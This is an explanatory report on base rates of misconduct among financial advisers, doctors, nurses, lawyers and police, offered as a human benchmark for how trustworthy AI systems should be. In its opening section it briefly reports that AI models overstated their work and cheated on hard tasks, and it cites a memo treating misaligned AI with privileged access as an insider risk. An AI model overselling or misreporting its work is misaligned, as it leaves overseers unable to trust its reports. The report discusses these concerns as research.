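# Base rates of misconduct among trusted professionals and employees

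## What counts as misconduct and what a base rate measures

The base rate of misconduct in an occupation is how often its members knowingly or recklessly break a serious rule of their role, measured against the number of people, years or actions in which they could have done so. Regulators and employers have long had reasons to want that number, and the spread of AI systems adds another, because people's conduct can serve as a standard for the systems that work beside them. Writers on AI already compare the two. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that organisations should treat AI models with privileged access as insider risks, much as they treat staff. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want to trust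 the model's judgment as people trust "experienced senior professionals". In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that a human colleague who oversold work and cheated as often as the AI models did on his hardest tasks would seem to him "pathologically dishonest", though he adds that traits which go together in people need not go together in AIs. Human-level alignment is the proposal that an AI system be at least as trustworthy as the people who now do the same work, and expressing that standard as a number requires measuring how often those people commit misconduct.

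### Misconduct, error and incompetence

Epidemiologists settle on a case definition before they count cases of a disease. The CDC's *Epidemiology Glossary* describes a case definition as a set of standard criteria for deciding whether a person has the condition. Counting misconduct also requires a definition. Here, misconduct means breaking a serious rule of one's role, either knowingly or recklessly (ignoring a known risk of breaking it).

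The federal rule published by ORI (2025), the Office of Research Integrity in the US health department, limits research misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and excludes "honest error or differences of opinion". A finding also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the field, and proof that misconduct more likely than not occurred. The researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Carelessness alone does not qualify as recklessness, which the rule defines as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

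A small difference in the facts can separate error from misconduct. A scientist who publishes a wrong result because two spreadsheet columns were misaligned has made an honest error. If a colleague had pointed out the misalignment a week earlier and the scientist had submitted the paper without checking, the case would be close to recklessness, and a committee would have to work out how clear the warning was.

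Employment practice also separates incompetence from misconduct. Acas' *Step 1*, guidance from Britain's workplace conciliation service, defines misconduct as behaviour that breaks the organisation's rules and capability as the ability to do the job properly. Under the guidance, employers should try training or mentoring before starting any formal procedure over capability. A financial adviser who recommends an unsuitable pension because he misunderstands it has a capability problem. If he knows he does not understand the product but still signs a form declaring that he has assessed its suitability, signing the form is arguably misconduct, although the poor advice is still incompetence. Acas also lists gross negligence, a serious lack of care, as an example of gross misconduct, so employers' disciplinary files will include some people who did not realise they were taking a risk.

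Minor rule-bending differs from both because it is usually deliberate. An author who reprints her own old paragraphs without saying so may be knowingly breaking a journal's rules. ORI's rule nonetheless excludes self-plagiarism and authorship disputes from research misconduct. A survey that asked scientists about "unethical practices" in general might well count her.

### A scale of severity

Sources set different thresholds for misconduct, so a figure means little unless the reader knows how serious the counted acts were. Four rough grades of seriousness are enough for most purposes.

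| Grade | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minor breach | A knowing breach that would normally bring a warning | A day's absence without leave; private use of a work account |
| Dismissible offence | An employer would probably dismiss, or a regulator suspend | Falsified work records; serious insubordination |
| Crime | The conduct meets the definition of a criminal offence, whether or not anyone prosecutes | Embezzlement; taking bribes; assault |
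| Catastrophic act | A deliberate act that could kill many people or do lasting damage to a country | A pilot crashing an airliner; an insider handing over weapons secrets |

The second grade follows the British government's *Taking disciplinary action against an employee*, which describes gross misconduct as misconduct serious enough to make dismissal likely. An act belongs to the highest grade whose test it meets, so most workplace fraud counts as crime even if the employer quietly lets the person go. Most minor breaches are not misconduct as defined above, but the scale includes them because surveys and personnel files often count them. Acas, for instance, gives absence without permission as an example of misconduct.

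Dismissible offences are the grade of misconduct with the least stable definition. Acas points out that what counts as gross misconduct can vary between organisations, so two employers with identical staff could report different numbers, whereas criminal law is at least consistent within a country. The rate at one grade also doesn't reveal the rate at another. If one in five people in a workforce has misused a work account and one in a million has sabotaged anything, a single misconduct rate for that workforce would not be useful.

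### Prevalence, incidence, career-long and per-action rates

The terms for rates also come from the study of disease. Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition on a given date. EUPATI's *Incidence & Prevalence* describes a second type, the share who have it during a specified period. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a period. Because misconduct is an act and not an ongoing condition, prevalence here always means the share of people who committed misconduct at least once within a stated period. When the period is a whole working life, the result is a career-long rate.

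The denominator of an incidence rate should include only people who could have become cases. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* teaches students to separate people at risk from those who are not, and to add up the "person-time" the first group spends at risk. If the rate measures how often nurses steal drugs from wards, a nurse on leave for a year adds no person-time for that year.

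An invented workforce shows how far apart these measures can lie. Suppose 10,000 people all stay in their jobs for 20 years, and each year produces 50 cases of misconduct. The incidence is 0.5% a year, and over the 20 years there are 1,000 cases. What share of the workforce has offended at least once? It depends entirely on who commits them:

- If every person runs the same 0.5% risk each year, whatever they did before, the chance of a clean career is 0.995 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 90.5%. Some 9.5% of the workforce offends at least once, close to the 10% that simple multiplication gives.
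- If 200 people commit five offences each, the career-long rate is 2%.
- In the extreme case where the same 50 people offend every year, it is 0.5%.

The yearly figure is the same in all three. Multiplying an annual rate by the length of a career therefore assumes that almost nobody reoffends, so the product is a ceiling on the share of people who ever offend. A survey in which 10% of people admit to having *ever* done something can also describe the same conduct as a register that adds 0.5% of the profession each year, even though the two figures seem far apart.

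A base rate also depends on when in people's careers it is measured. Suppose 10% of employees offend at some point in a 20-year career, the risk is spread evenly over those years, and nobody loses their job for offending. In a workforce spread evenly from new hires to people with 20 years of service, only about 5% will have offended so far, because employees are on average halfway through their careers.

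A per-action rate divides the number of acts of misconduct by the number of actions, or by the number of opportunities. If each of the 10,000 employees makes 2,000 decisions a year, and 50 of those 20 million decisions are corrupt, the rate is one in 400,000. But if only five of each employee's 2,000 decisions offered a real chance to profit, there were 50,000 opportunities and the rate is one in 1,000, which is 400 times higher for the same workforce. Acts are as hard to count as opportunities, because a single disciplinary case may consist of 40 false invoices, and 50 such cases would contain 2,000 acts.

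### From the true rate to the recorded rate

Most figures for misconduct come from official or company records, and a case has to survive several steps before it gets there. Somebody must notice it. Somebody must then report it, and an employer, regulator or court must find it proved. In symbols that anyone can check:

recorded rate = true rate × share detected × share of detected cases reported and proved

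This is ordinary conditional probability, with each share taken among the cases that got through the step before.

Two professions with the same rate of misconduct can have recorded rates that differ tenfold. In a hypothetical example, 2% of members of each profession commit misconduct each year. In the first, clients receive itemised statements and an outside body audits the accounts, so half of all cases come to light, and 80% of those end in a recorded finding. The recorded rate is 2% × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8%. In the second, members work alone for clients who cannot judge the work, so only 10% of cases come to light. Employers settle most of those privately, so only 40% end in a finding, and the recorded rate is 2% × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.08%.

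Inferring the true rate of misconduct from the recorded rate is harder. A recorded rate of 0.08% is consistent with a true rate of 2% if one case in 25 is recorded, or 0.2% if two in five are. The record alone isn't enough to tell which is right, so researchers need separate methods to estimate the share of cases that go unrecorded.

The identity leaves out false findings, which matter more when rates are low. If a profession disciplined one innocent member in 10,000 each year, that would add about 0.01 percentage points to its recorded rate. This is trivial beside a rate of 0.8%, but an eighth as large as a rate of 0.08%. The share detected also depends on whether one counts acts or people. If each act has an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, a person who commits five has a 41% chance of being caught at least once, so records include a larger share of repeat offenders than of their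 offences.

London's Metropolitan Police illustrates how greater detection can raise the amount of misconduct recorded. The force's January 2026 statement, *Met continues drive to raise standards following historical vetting review*, reports about 550 forced exits in the previous year, compared with 150 in 2020. Over roughly the same period, internal reports of wrongdoing trebled, and the force assigned 200 more officers to uncovering it. It also tightened its vetting standards, so some of the exits reflect a stricter rule. Some of the rise may be real as well, since the force had let in recruits it should have refused. But increased detection is a much more plausible explanation than a near-quadrupling of actual misconduct in five years.

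Cases can also drop out after detection. Police Professional's *Don't copy MPS on skipped hearings, forces told* (2026) reports that the police inspectorate urged other forces not to adopt the Metropolitan Police's policy of declining to hold misconduct hearings for officers who resign during a gross misconduct investigation. Without a hearing there is no finding, however strong the evidence, so a count of proved cases will miss these officers. Time limits have a similar effect. ORI's rule generally covers only research misconduct that occurred within six years of the allegation, with exceptions such as when the researcher continues to cite the suspect work.

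### What vetting selects for

All these rates describe people who have already been vetted, and vetting happens at several stages of a career. Entrants to licensed professions such as medicine and law have to qualify and satisfy a regulator that they are of good character. Employers also check backgrounds and references, and a probationary period lets them watch new recruits at work before committing to them. Dismissal or the loss of a licence remains possible until retirement.

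It is uncertain how well the entry checks work, partly because an organisation rarely learns how the people it turned away would have behaved. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security could teach people worried about AI insiders, acknowledges that many of the field's established practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

A Metropolitan Police review covered the ten years to April 2023, during which the force vetted some recruits inadequately while it hurried to meet a national recruitment target. Around 5,100 recruits went through only limited checks, and for just over four years the force did not obtain some or all references. The review estimated that about 1,200 people who joined, out of some 27,300 applications (4.4%), might have been refused under proper vetting. A panel also overturned vetting refusals for 114 people who went on to join. STV News'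 *Two serial rapists among police officers not properly vetted* reports that 25 of the 114 later committed misconduct or faced a criminal accusation.

That is 22%, which looks high for a police force and suggests, though only weakly, that the vetting officers had noticed something. The figure mixes accusations with established misconduct, and there is no matching figure for ordinary recruits followed over the same years. The panel presumably let through the rejected applicants it thought least risky, so the 391 whose refusals it upheld might have done worse. But 89 of the 114 were neither accused of misconduct nor found to have committed it, and the original decision would have kept them out too. STV News also reports that 131 officers and staff who had not been fully checked went on to commit crimes or misconduct. That number can't be turned into a rate, because the shortcuts affected several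 groups of very different sizes: the 5,100 recruits, another 3,338 people whose vetting was due for renewal, and up to 17,355 applicants with missing references.

Even thorough checks go out of date. The force says that vetting and references "only provide an indication at a point in time", and it now screens its entire workforce against crime and intelligence databases every day.

Dismissal also changes who remains in a workforce, so studying only current staff can be misleading. If the employer in the earlier example, with a 0.5% yearly risk, caught and dismissed every offender immediately, a survey of current staff would find nobody with a past offence, even though nearly 10% of each intake would offend within 20 years. If detection is imperfect, the remaining staff consist of people who have not offended and offenders who have not been caught.

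The yearly rate also falls as a group of recruits ages, if some people are more prone to misconduct than others. Suppose 50 recruits in every 1,000 have an 8% chance of offending each year, and the other 950 have a 0.1% chance. The group starts with an incidence of about 0.5%. If the employer dismisses every offender, fewer than half of the 50 high-risk recruits remain after ten years, and incidence among the remaining staff is a little under 0.3%, even though no individual has become more honest. A figure taken from experienced staff will therefore understate the rate for the profession as a whole, and one taken from new recruits will overstate the rate for senior members.

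## Misconduct records of financial advisers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, requires financial advisers to disclose customer complaints, regulatory actions, criminal charges, bankruptcies and departures from jobs after allegations. It publishes much of this on BrokerCheck, a public website. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used BrokerCheck to count misconduct across the whole occupation and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of it. This figure leaves out unrecorded misconduct, and their definition of misconduct covers more than knowing or reckless breaches.

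### What the 7% counts

The data cover about 1.2 million people who were on FINRA's register at some point between 2005 and 2015, roughly half of whom had left the industry by the end of that period. The working-paper version of the study (Egan, Matvos and Seru 2016) gives the detailed breakdown. FINRA sorts disclosures into 23 categories, six of which the researchers treat as misconduct.

| Type of disclosure | Advisers receiving one in a given year | Advisers with one on record |
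|---|---|---|
| Customer dispute, settled with a payment | 0.317% | 3.71% |
| Left a job after allegations | 0.183% | 0.98% |
| Regulatory action, final | 0.096% | 1.23% |
| Criminal charge, final outcome | 0.025% | 2.05% |
| Customer dispute, award or judgment for the customer | 0.017% | 0.57% |
| Civil court action, final | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| **Any of these six** | 0.603% | 7.28% |
| **Any disclosure at all** | 1.620% | 12.73% |

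Some advisers appear in several rows, so the rows add up to more than the totals.

The other 17 categories include personal bankruptcies, unpaid court judgments, pending complaints, and complaints that the firm denied or the customer withdrew. Adding them raises the share of advisers with a record from 7.3% to 12.7%, but some of these disclosures, such as a bankruptcy after a divorce, don't involve breaking any rule of the job. People confuse the two figures. In ThinkAdvisor (2016), a recruiter responding to the study described the 12% as advisers accused of bad behaviour, although some had disclosed only a debt. The larger figure is mainly useful for checking the data against FINRA's own count, which was 12.6% in March 2016.

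In an average year, 0.6% of advisers received a misconduct disclosure, and 7.28% of advisers have at least one on their record. The average adviser had about 11 years' experience, and 11 years at 0.6% comes to a little under 7%. The two figures are close partly by luck. Repeat offenders should make the share with a record well below 7%, so something else must be raising it, and old criminal charges are a likely candidate. At 0.025% a year, 11 years would put a criminal disclosure on about 0.3% of records, but 2.05% of advisers have one. Most of these charges probably date from before the person became an adviser, and some may have had nothing to do with money. The category also includes charges that ended in acquittal or dismissal.

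The median payment to customers was $40,000, more than half the median net worth of an American household in 2011, and a few very large settlements raised the mean to about $550,000. Egan and colleagues had amounts for only 45.8% of misconduct disclosures. A dismissal or a regulatory fine may involve no payment to a customer, so the $40,000 median describes only cases that ended in compensation.

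### Repeat offending and rehiring

About a third of advisers with misconduct records are repeat offenders, according to the published abstract. The working paper also gives 27% for advisers on the register in 2015. Both figures are far higher than they would be if every adviser had the same 0.6% yearly risk of a misconduct disclosure. Advisers stayed in the data for an average of 3.6 years after their first disclosure, so at that risk only about 2% would have received another in that time (1 − 0.994^3.6).

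The extra risk fades slowly. Among advisers with a new misconduct disclosure, 11% received another the following year, about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. A single fraud can lead several clients to complain over a couple of years, which probably inflates the 11%. Such clusters of complaints can't easily explain the ninth-year rate, which was still two and a half times the average.

Egan and colleagues report that prior offenders are five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. In any given year, roughly 2.8% of advisers with a record receive a new disclosure, against 0.4% of those without, a gap of 2.4 percentage points and a ratio of between six and seven. The gap shrinks only to 1.9 points when advisers are compared with others in the same firm, county and year, so most of it exists among people who work in the same place. Some of those people do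 different jobs, however, and a trader who never meets customers is unlikely to receive a customer complaint. Among advisers still active, the gap is 1.4 points after controlling for assets managed, revenue and a quality rating.

Employers do punish misconduct. In the year after a misconduct disclosure, 48% of advisers leave their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. Some of the 48% would have left anyway, so the figure slightly overstates the punishment. Of those who leave, 44% join another firm in the industry within a year, not much below the 52% for leavers without recent misconduct. A year after the disclosure, 52% of offenders are still at the same firm, 21% are at a new one and 27% have left the industry. The new jobs pay nearly $15,000 a year less than those found by colleagues who left the same firm in the same year.

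FINRA itself removes comparatively few advisers. It suspended or barred about 700 in 2015, whereas a yearly rate of 0.5% would imply more than 3,000 advisers with new misconduct disclosures that year. Because most offenders stay on the register, the 7% figure reflects the industry's tolerance of misconduct as well as how often it occurs.

### Firms that specialise in misconduct

Among firms with at least 100 advisers, the median firm in 2015 had misconduct records for 5% of its advisers, and a quarter of firms had them for more than 10%. The figure was 19.6% at Oppenheimer & Co. and 0.88% at Goldman Sachs. The type of business explains part of this spread. UBS Financial Services, the bank's wealth-management arm, had 15.1%, while UBS Securities, its investment-banking arm, had 1.5%. This gap more plausibly reflects wealth managers having more customers who might complain than a difference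 in honesty between the two arms' employees. But differences between firms persist after allowing for business model and regulation.

Egan and colleagues argue that some firms specialise in misconduct. If every firm cared equally about its reputation, nobody would hire an adviser whom another firm had dismissed for cheating customers. In their data, firms with more offenders are less likely to part with an adviser over a new offence, and they also hire more offenders. For each additional percentage point of a firm's advisers disciplined in one year, the share of the next year's recruits with recent misconduct is about 0.7 points higher. The researchers argue that these firms keep their customers because many people don't know that BrokerCheck exists or can't interpret its records, while more sophisticated investors go to firms with clean reputations. Misconduct was indeed more common at firms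 serving retail investors and in counties with more elderly people and fewer graduates.

The study found the same pattern in cases started by customers and in cases started by firms or regulators, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because retail or elderly customers complain more readily. The evidence is correlational and doesn't show that any firm set out to recruit dishonest advisers. Some firms may just find them profitable. By the study's rough estimate, dismissing an offender avoids $55,000 of expected settlements in the following year. Offenders who kept their jobs brought in $52,000 more revenue a year than offenders who left, which is nearly as much. The $55,000 depends on rare, very large settlements, and a manager who had seen only typical ones would put the saving nearer $4,000.

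The share of advisers with a misconduct record still varied widely between firms in January 2024. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2024), in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers*, put the overall share at about one in 15. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports from the same study that the share was below 2% at a quarter of firms with at least 100 advisers and 36% in the top 1% of firms.

Publicity seems to have had some effect. The 2016 paper named the 20 large firms with the highest rates, and over the following years the average share of their staff with a past misconduct record fell from 12.3% to 11%. The share barely changed at the next 20 firms, which the paper had not named. Egan and colleagues describe the fall as a 10% reduction in misconduct, but a firm can lower the share by getting rid of staff who have a record. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Service quality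 in the financial advisory industry* (2024), Egan recalled that one of the worst-ranked firms had said it was doing so.

A firm may have a high rate of misconduct because offenders gather there or because working there turns people into offenders. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, used mergers to separate the two explanations, since a merger gives advisers new colleagues they did not choose. They compared branches of the same merging firm to exclude the effects of company-wide policy changes. They found that advisers became more likely to commit misconduct when the merger brought them colleagues with a history of it. But honest colleagues rarely improve dishonest ones, they write in a summary for the American Association for Physician Leadership. The earlier working paper, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), gives the example of Stratton Oakmont, a firm expelled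 from the industry for fraud. Many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds.

Because of peer influence, the 7% rate depends partly on how the industry distributes offenders among offices. If the same advisers worked in different offices, the rate might be different. Peer influence does not bias the figure, however, because an adviser's offence goes on the record whoever inspired it.

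### Erased records and changes of regulator

Complaints stay on BrokerCheck permanently unless the broker persuades arbitrators to delete them, which is called expungement. According to FINRA's *Expungement Discussion Paper* (2022), arbitrators may do this only if the complaint is factually impossible, clearly erroneous or false, or if the broker had no part in the alleged misconduct. In *Deleting misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) identified 6,660 expungement requests between 2007 and 2016, equivalent to 12% of the allegations that customers and firms reported. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits, although regulators had expected expungement to be an extraordinary remedy. An earlier version of *Deleting misconduct* puts the success rate of all attempts at 70%.

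Brokers with prior expungements were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, which suggests that arbitrators did not delete only baseless complaints. Failed attempts at expungement predicted new misconduct even more strongly, so arbitrators may have had some ability to recognise the worst cases. Because arbitrators are assigned at random and some are more lenient than others, Honigsberg and Jacob could compare similar brokers whose arbitrators differed in leniency. They found that obtaining expungement made a broker more likely to reoffend than being refused it.

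Expungement makes the 7% too low, though probably not by much. Deleting 70% of 12% removes about 8% of allegations. If the deleted allegations resembled the rest, and each was the adviser's only one, restoring them all would raise the share of advisers with a record from 7.3% to about 8%. Some of the deleted allegations were presumably false. *The broker's case for a chance at a clean record*, a column in InvestmentNews, argues that brokers are the ones harmed by a flawed process.

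Advisers can also leave FINRA's register and keep working in finance. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules meant to nudge brokers with bad records out of the industry. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors*, found that thousands of high-risk brokers left FINRA's oversight as a result. Most stayed in financial services, and 98% are registered with state regulators as insurance producers, meaning people licensed to sell insurance. Those who had committed misconduct under FINRA continued to offend at higher rates in insurance. *Investors beware*, a summary of the research from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that nearly 11% of former FINRA members still working in financial services have a history of misconduct.

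A count of FINRA's current members therefore understates the rate among everyone who sells financial products to the public. It also makes the trend hard to interpret. The difference between 7.3% and one in 15 is about 4,000 people in a workforce of 640,000, so departures to insurance could account for most of the apparent improvement.

### Whether settled complaints show wrongdoing

SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, told ThinkAdvisor in 2016 that the study overstated misconduct by counting offences unrelated to the adviser's work and complaints about investments that had lost value in volatile markets. Both criticisms have some merit. A firm may pay a customer $20,000 because fighting the claim would cost more, and the study counts the payment as misconduct by the adviser even though nobody has tested the allegation.

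The timing of complaints partly supports SIFMA. The yearly misconduct rate was about 0.5% in 2005, rose to almost 1% in 2008 and 2009, and then fell back to about 0.5%. The rise probably happened because losses in the financial crisis made customers look harder at their accounts, not because advisers became twice as dishonest. Some of the resulting complaints probably exposed old misconduct, and others reflected only disappointment. The allegations are also mixed. About 21% of misconduct disclosures mention unsuitable investments, which an adviser may recommend out of greed or ignorance, and 6% mention negligence. Only 8% mention fraud, though 15% mention unauthorised activity.

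The breakdown by category allows a rough correction. Excluding settled disputes lowers the share of advisers with a record from 7.28% to between 3.6% and 4.9%, depending on how many advisers have disclosures of more than one kind. Also excluding criminal charges and departures after allegations leaves only the outcomes of regulatory actions, arbitrations and civil suits. At most 1.8% of advisers have one of these on record, and at most 0.12% receive one in a given year. This last measure is too strict because it omits criminal convictions and well-founded dismissals.

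Settlements are also better evidence than SIFMA's objection implies. Egan and colleagues found that each of the six categories predicts later misconduct, and that even complaints the firm denied or the customer withdrew predict it to some extent. Advisers are more likely to leave their firms after a settled complaint, and the firm usually knows more about the case than an outsider can. When they kept only clearer allegations of dishonesty, such as forgery, unauthorised trading and churning (excessive trading to earn commissions), Egan and colleagues found similar patterns of reoffending, job loss and rehiring. An honest adviser who sells risky products to nervous customers might also attract repeated complaints, so repetition alone doesn't prove dishonesty.

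A share of 2% to 5% is easier to defend than 7% for knowing or reckless breaches that were detected and recorded. All these percentages would be higher among advisers who deal with the public, because the register also includes staff who have passed the exams but have no clients. Egan and colleagues estimate that 25–28% of Oppenheimer's client-facing advisers had a misconduct record, compared with 19.6% when staff without clients are included.

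## Disciplinary action against doctors, nurses and lawyers

In the research on financial advisers, a settled customer complaint counted as misconduct. Doctors, nurses and lawyers usually get a disciplinary record only after a licensing authority has investigated and sanctioned them. In the US these authorities sanction roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of licensees each year. But many sanctions are for poor care or paperwork, and the rate in any one state depends heavily on how its authority enforces the rules.

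### From complaint to sanction

Most cases start with a complaint, often from a patient or client. Staff screen it and either close it or pass it to investigators. If the investigators find enough evidence, lawyers draw up formal charges, and the case ends in a settlement, a hearing or a dismissal.

The Medical Board of California's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) lists 9,707 complaints about doctors received between July 2024 and June 2025. The board's complaint unit sent 1,012 (about one in ten) to investigators, and 445 cases (about one for every 22 complaints) went on to the state's Attorney General, whose office handles the charges. The board reported 518 adverse actions against doctors to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal register. That is more than 445 partly because cases can take over a year, and presumably also because some actions bypass the Attorney General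 or generate several reports.

The complaint unit closed 7,584 complaints without sending them any further. It found no violation in 1,489 of these, and 1,586 were outside the board's jurisdiction. It closed another 1,601 for insufficient evidence and 1,439 because the complainant did not respond. At least 40% of the closures therefore left open whether the doctor had done anything wrong.

Bar authorities also screen out most complaints. Virginia's state bar received 3,091 complaints about lawyers in the year to June 2020, according to JD Supra, and screened out 79% in early review. It disciplined 74 lawyers publicly and 54 privately. *After the Complaint*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports that about 5% of the complaints handled by Massachusetts's intake service in 2025 went to formal investigation.

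Public registers leave out private discipline. In 2003, 3,725 lawyers received public sanctions and another 2,495 received private ones, according to American Bar Association figures summarised by LawSites (2005), so a public register would have missed 40% of them. Some minor cases never lead to sanctions. In Washington State, a lawyer can have a grievance dismissed by signing and completing a diversion contract. Washington State Bar News' *2024 Snapshot* (2025) lists nine referrals to diversion in 2024, when 50 lawyers were disciplined.

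Nearly one doctor in four in a Medscape survey had been investigated by a medical board, according to *25% of physicians have faced a medical board investigation at least once* (Becker's ASC Review, 2024). That is plausible given California's figures. The state has 1,012 investigations a year among 155,303 licensed doctors, which is 0.65% a year, or about 20% over 30 years if no doctor is investigated twice. Fewer than half of California's investigations led to a referral for charges, so an investigation is weak evidence of misconduct.

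### Yearly rates

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) counts every kind of action that state medical boards take, about 8,000 a year according to MDLinx's *4 common reasons doctors get disciplined by state medical boards*. The categories in FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* include non-punitive administrative actions, such as those over an unpaid licensing fee.

The consumer group Public Citizen uses NPDB data to count only actions that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practise. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (Oshel and Steinbrook, 2024) includes revocations, suspensions, restrictions and licences surrendered under investigation. Oshel and Steinbrook leave out probation because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable.

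The best national count for nurses is in *A Comparison of Discipline Between Nurses Holding a Multi- or Single-State License* (Zhong, Martin and Alexander, 2022), a study by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing. The figures for lawyers are from the ABA's discipline survey for 2018, as summarised in Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*. Norway's health regulator took 950 actions against doctors from 2011 to 2018, according to *Medical malpractice in Norway*.

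| Group | All actions, per year | Serious actions only, per year |
|---|---|---|
| US doctors, FSMB | About 8,000 among just over 1 million doctors (0.8%) | Not separated |
| US doctors, NPDB, 2021–23 | Not counted here | 1,245 on about 1.54 million licences (0.08%) |
| California doctors | 518 on 155,303 licences, 2024–25 (0.33%) | 113 on 155,684 licences, 2021–23 (0.07%) |
| US nurses, 2019 | 11,397 of 4,847,695 (0.24%) | Not separated |
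| US lawyers, 2018 | 2,872 of about 1.3 million, public only (0.22%) | Up to 2,005 of about 1.3 million (0.15%) |
| Virginia lawyers, 2019–20 | 74 of 31,693, public only (0.23%) | 47 of 31,693 (0.15%) |
| Norwegian doctors, 2018 | 140 of about 26,000 (0.5%) | 62 of about 26,000 (0.2%) |

For lawyers, "serious" means suspension or disbarment. Both sets of percentages are approximate, because the figure of 1.3 million US lawyers is rounded and the figure of 26,000 Norwegian doctors is based on an assumed rate of about five practising doctors for every 1,000 people.

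The two national figures for US doctors differ tenfold partly because they measure different things. The FSMB's 8,000 is a count of actions, and one doctor can receive several, including when other states repeat the same discipline. The NPDB rate is per licence, and many doctors hold more than one. Dividing by the number of doctors instead would raise the rate of serious actions to at most 0.12%.

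Whether a single sanction is classed as minor or serious can also change the rate a great deal. Public Citizen's earlier rankings used FSMB data and counted probation as serious. The Los Angeles Times' *California lags behind most states in disciplining doctors, report finds* reports that they gave a national rate of 3.05 per 1,000 doctors for 2009. That is nearly four times the current 0.81, but the difference doesn't show a fourfold improvement in doctors' behaviour.

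The discipline rate for nurses depends heavily on which nurses are counted. Some states belong to a compact that lets a nurse with one multistate licence work in all of them. In those states, 0.11% of nurses with a multistate licence were disciplined in 2019, compared with 0.40% of nurses without one. Nurses with a criminal conviction or a disciplinary history may not qualify for the multistate licence, so the compact sorts nurses partly by past conduct. The overall rate was 0.24% in compact states and 0.23% elsewhere, which suggests that this sorting had little effect on the overall rate.

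### What the sanctions are for

*Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* (Saver, 2024) analysed 3,128 proceedings in the five most populous states, most of them from January 2020 to May 2023. Boards often sanctioned a doctor on several grounds at once, so the research assistants, who had legal training, coded 6,655 offences.

| Ground | Share of offences | Share of proceedings |
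|---|---|---|
| Negligence or incompetence | 28.7% | 61% |
| Other, mostly discipline following another state's | 16.6% | 35% |
| Record-keeping | 14.9% | 32% |
| Inappropriate prescribing | 13.5% | 29% |
| Criminal activity | 9.0% | 19% |
| Alcohol or substance abuse | 4.8% | 10% |
| Sexual or boundary misconduct with patients | 3.0% | 6% |

Crime and sexual misconduct are the clearest cases of knowing wrongdoing. Between 19% and 25% of proceedings involved at least one of them, depending on how often the two coincided. If the same shares applied to California's 518 actions, boards would sanction between 0.06% and 0.09% of doctors a year on these grounds. Fraud and drug diversion would raise that rate by an amount that is hard to estimate. Fraud made up at most 9% of offences, and the prescribing category includes everything from inadequate documentation to selling drugs.

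Some crimes also break no rule of the job. California's board made one doctor's licence inactive after she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the 2021 Capitol riot, though it had taken no action over her promotion of discredited COVID-19 treatments. Saver cites a theory that underfunded boards favour grounds that are easy to prove, such as an existing conviction. If so, crime is over-represented in the table compared with offences that need a long investigation.

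*Patterns in Actions Against Physician Licenses Related to Substance Use* covers 5,023 actions between 2004 and 2020, or about 300 a year. It includes only cases of substance use and psychological or physical impairment, and 76% of these were related to substance use. Becker's Hospital Review reported the finding as *76% of physician license actions related to substance abuse*, which omits this restriction. Health problems therefore account for a smaller share of all physician license actions than the headline suggests.

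Zhong and colleagues list the grounds for disciplining nurses with multistate licences and nurses in states outside the compact. Boards recorded 10,977 violations by 6,629 nurses, but classed 68% of the violations as "other", which may include a good deal of dishonesty. Criminal convictions made up 9.5%, inability to practise safely because of alcohol or drugs 5.5%, and substandard care 5.1%. Only 360 violations were for false reports or falsified records, or about one for every 10,000 nurses that year.

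The data on lawyers are less detailed. JD Supra reports that the leading grounds for discipline in Virginia were competence, diligence and the management of trust accounts. Trust-account violations are hard to classify without reading the cases, because they can be either theft from a client or careless bookkeeping.

### Conduct or enforcement

Ohio's medical board took 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 licensed doctors a year in 2021–23, the highest rate among boards with at least 5,000 licensees. Neighbouring Indiana had the lowest, at 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to believe doctors behave worse in one state than another, and attribute the whole difference to the boards.

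They have no independent measure of conduct. An elevenfold difference in conduct between neighbouring states is hard to believe, although the records of financial advisers suggest that groups of professionals can really differ. Chance can't explain the gap in disciplinary rates either. At the national rate, Indiana's board would have taken about 78 serious actions against the state's 32,000 licensed doctors over the three years, but it took 16.

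Disciplinary rates also change faster than a profession's character could. Massachusetts took 52 serious actions in 2020, 18 in 2021 and 14 in 2022. The pandemic may have disrupted some boards' work, but large swings continued after it. The Arizona Medical Board's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) shows that reprimands rose from 13 to 37 in one year and probations from 12 to 33, while complaints rose by only 23%.

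Some of the variation comes from differences in reporting. According to NPDB data, Pennsylvania's main medical board took no serious actions in 2023, and Oshel and Steinbrook confirmed with the data bank that it had received no reports of any. Yet the Pennsylvania Department of State lists five revocations, 17 suspensions and 11 surrendered licences for that year. Using the state's counts for 2021–23 would raise the rate from 0.26 to about 0.73 per 1,000 and move Pennsylvania from near the bottom of the ranking to the middle. The state's figures may include other licensees and count some cases twice, so 0.73 is probably too high.

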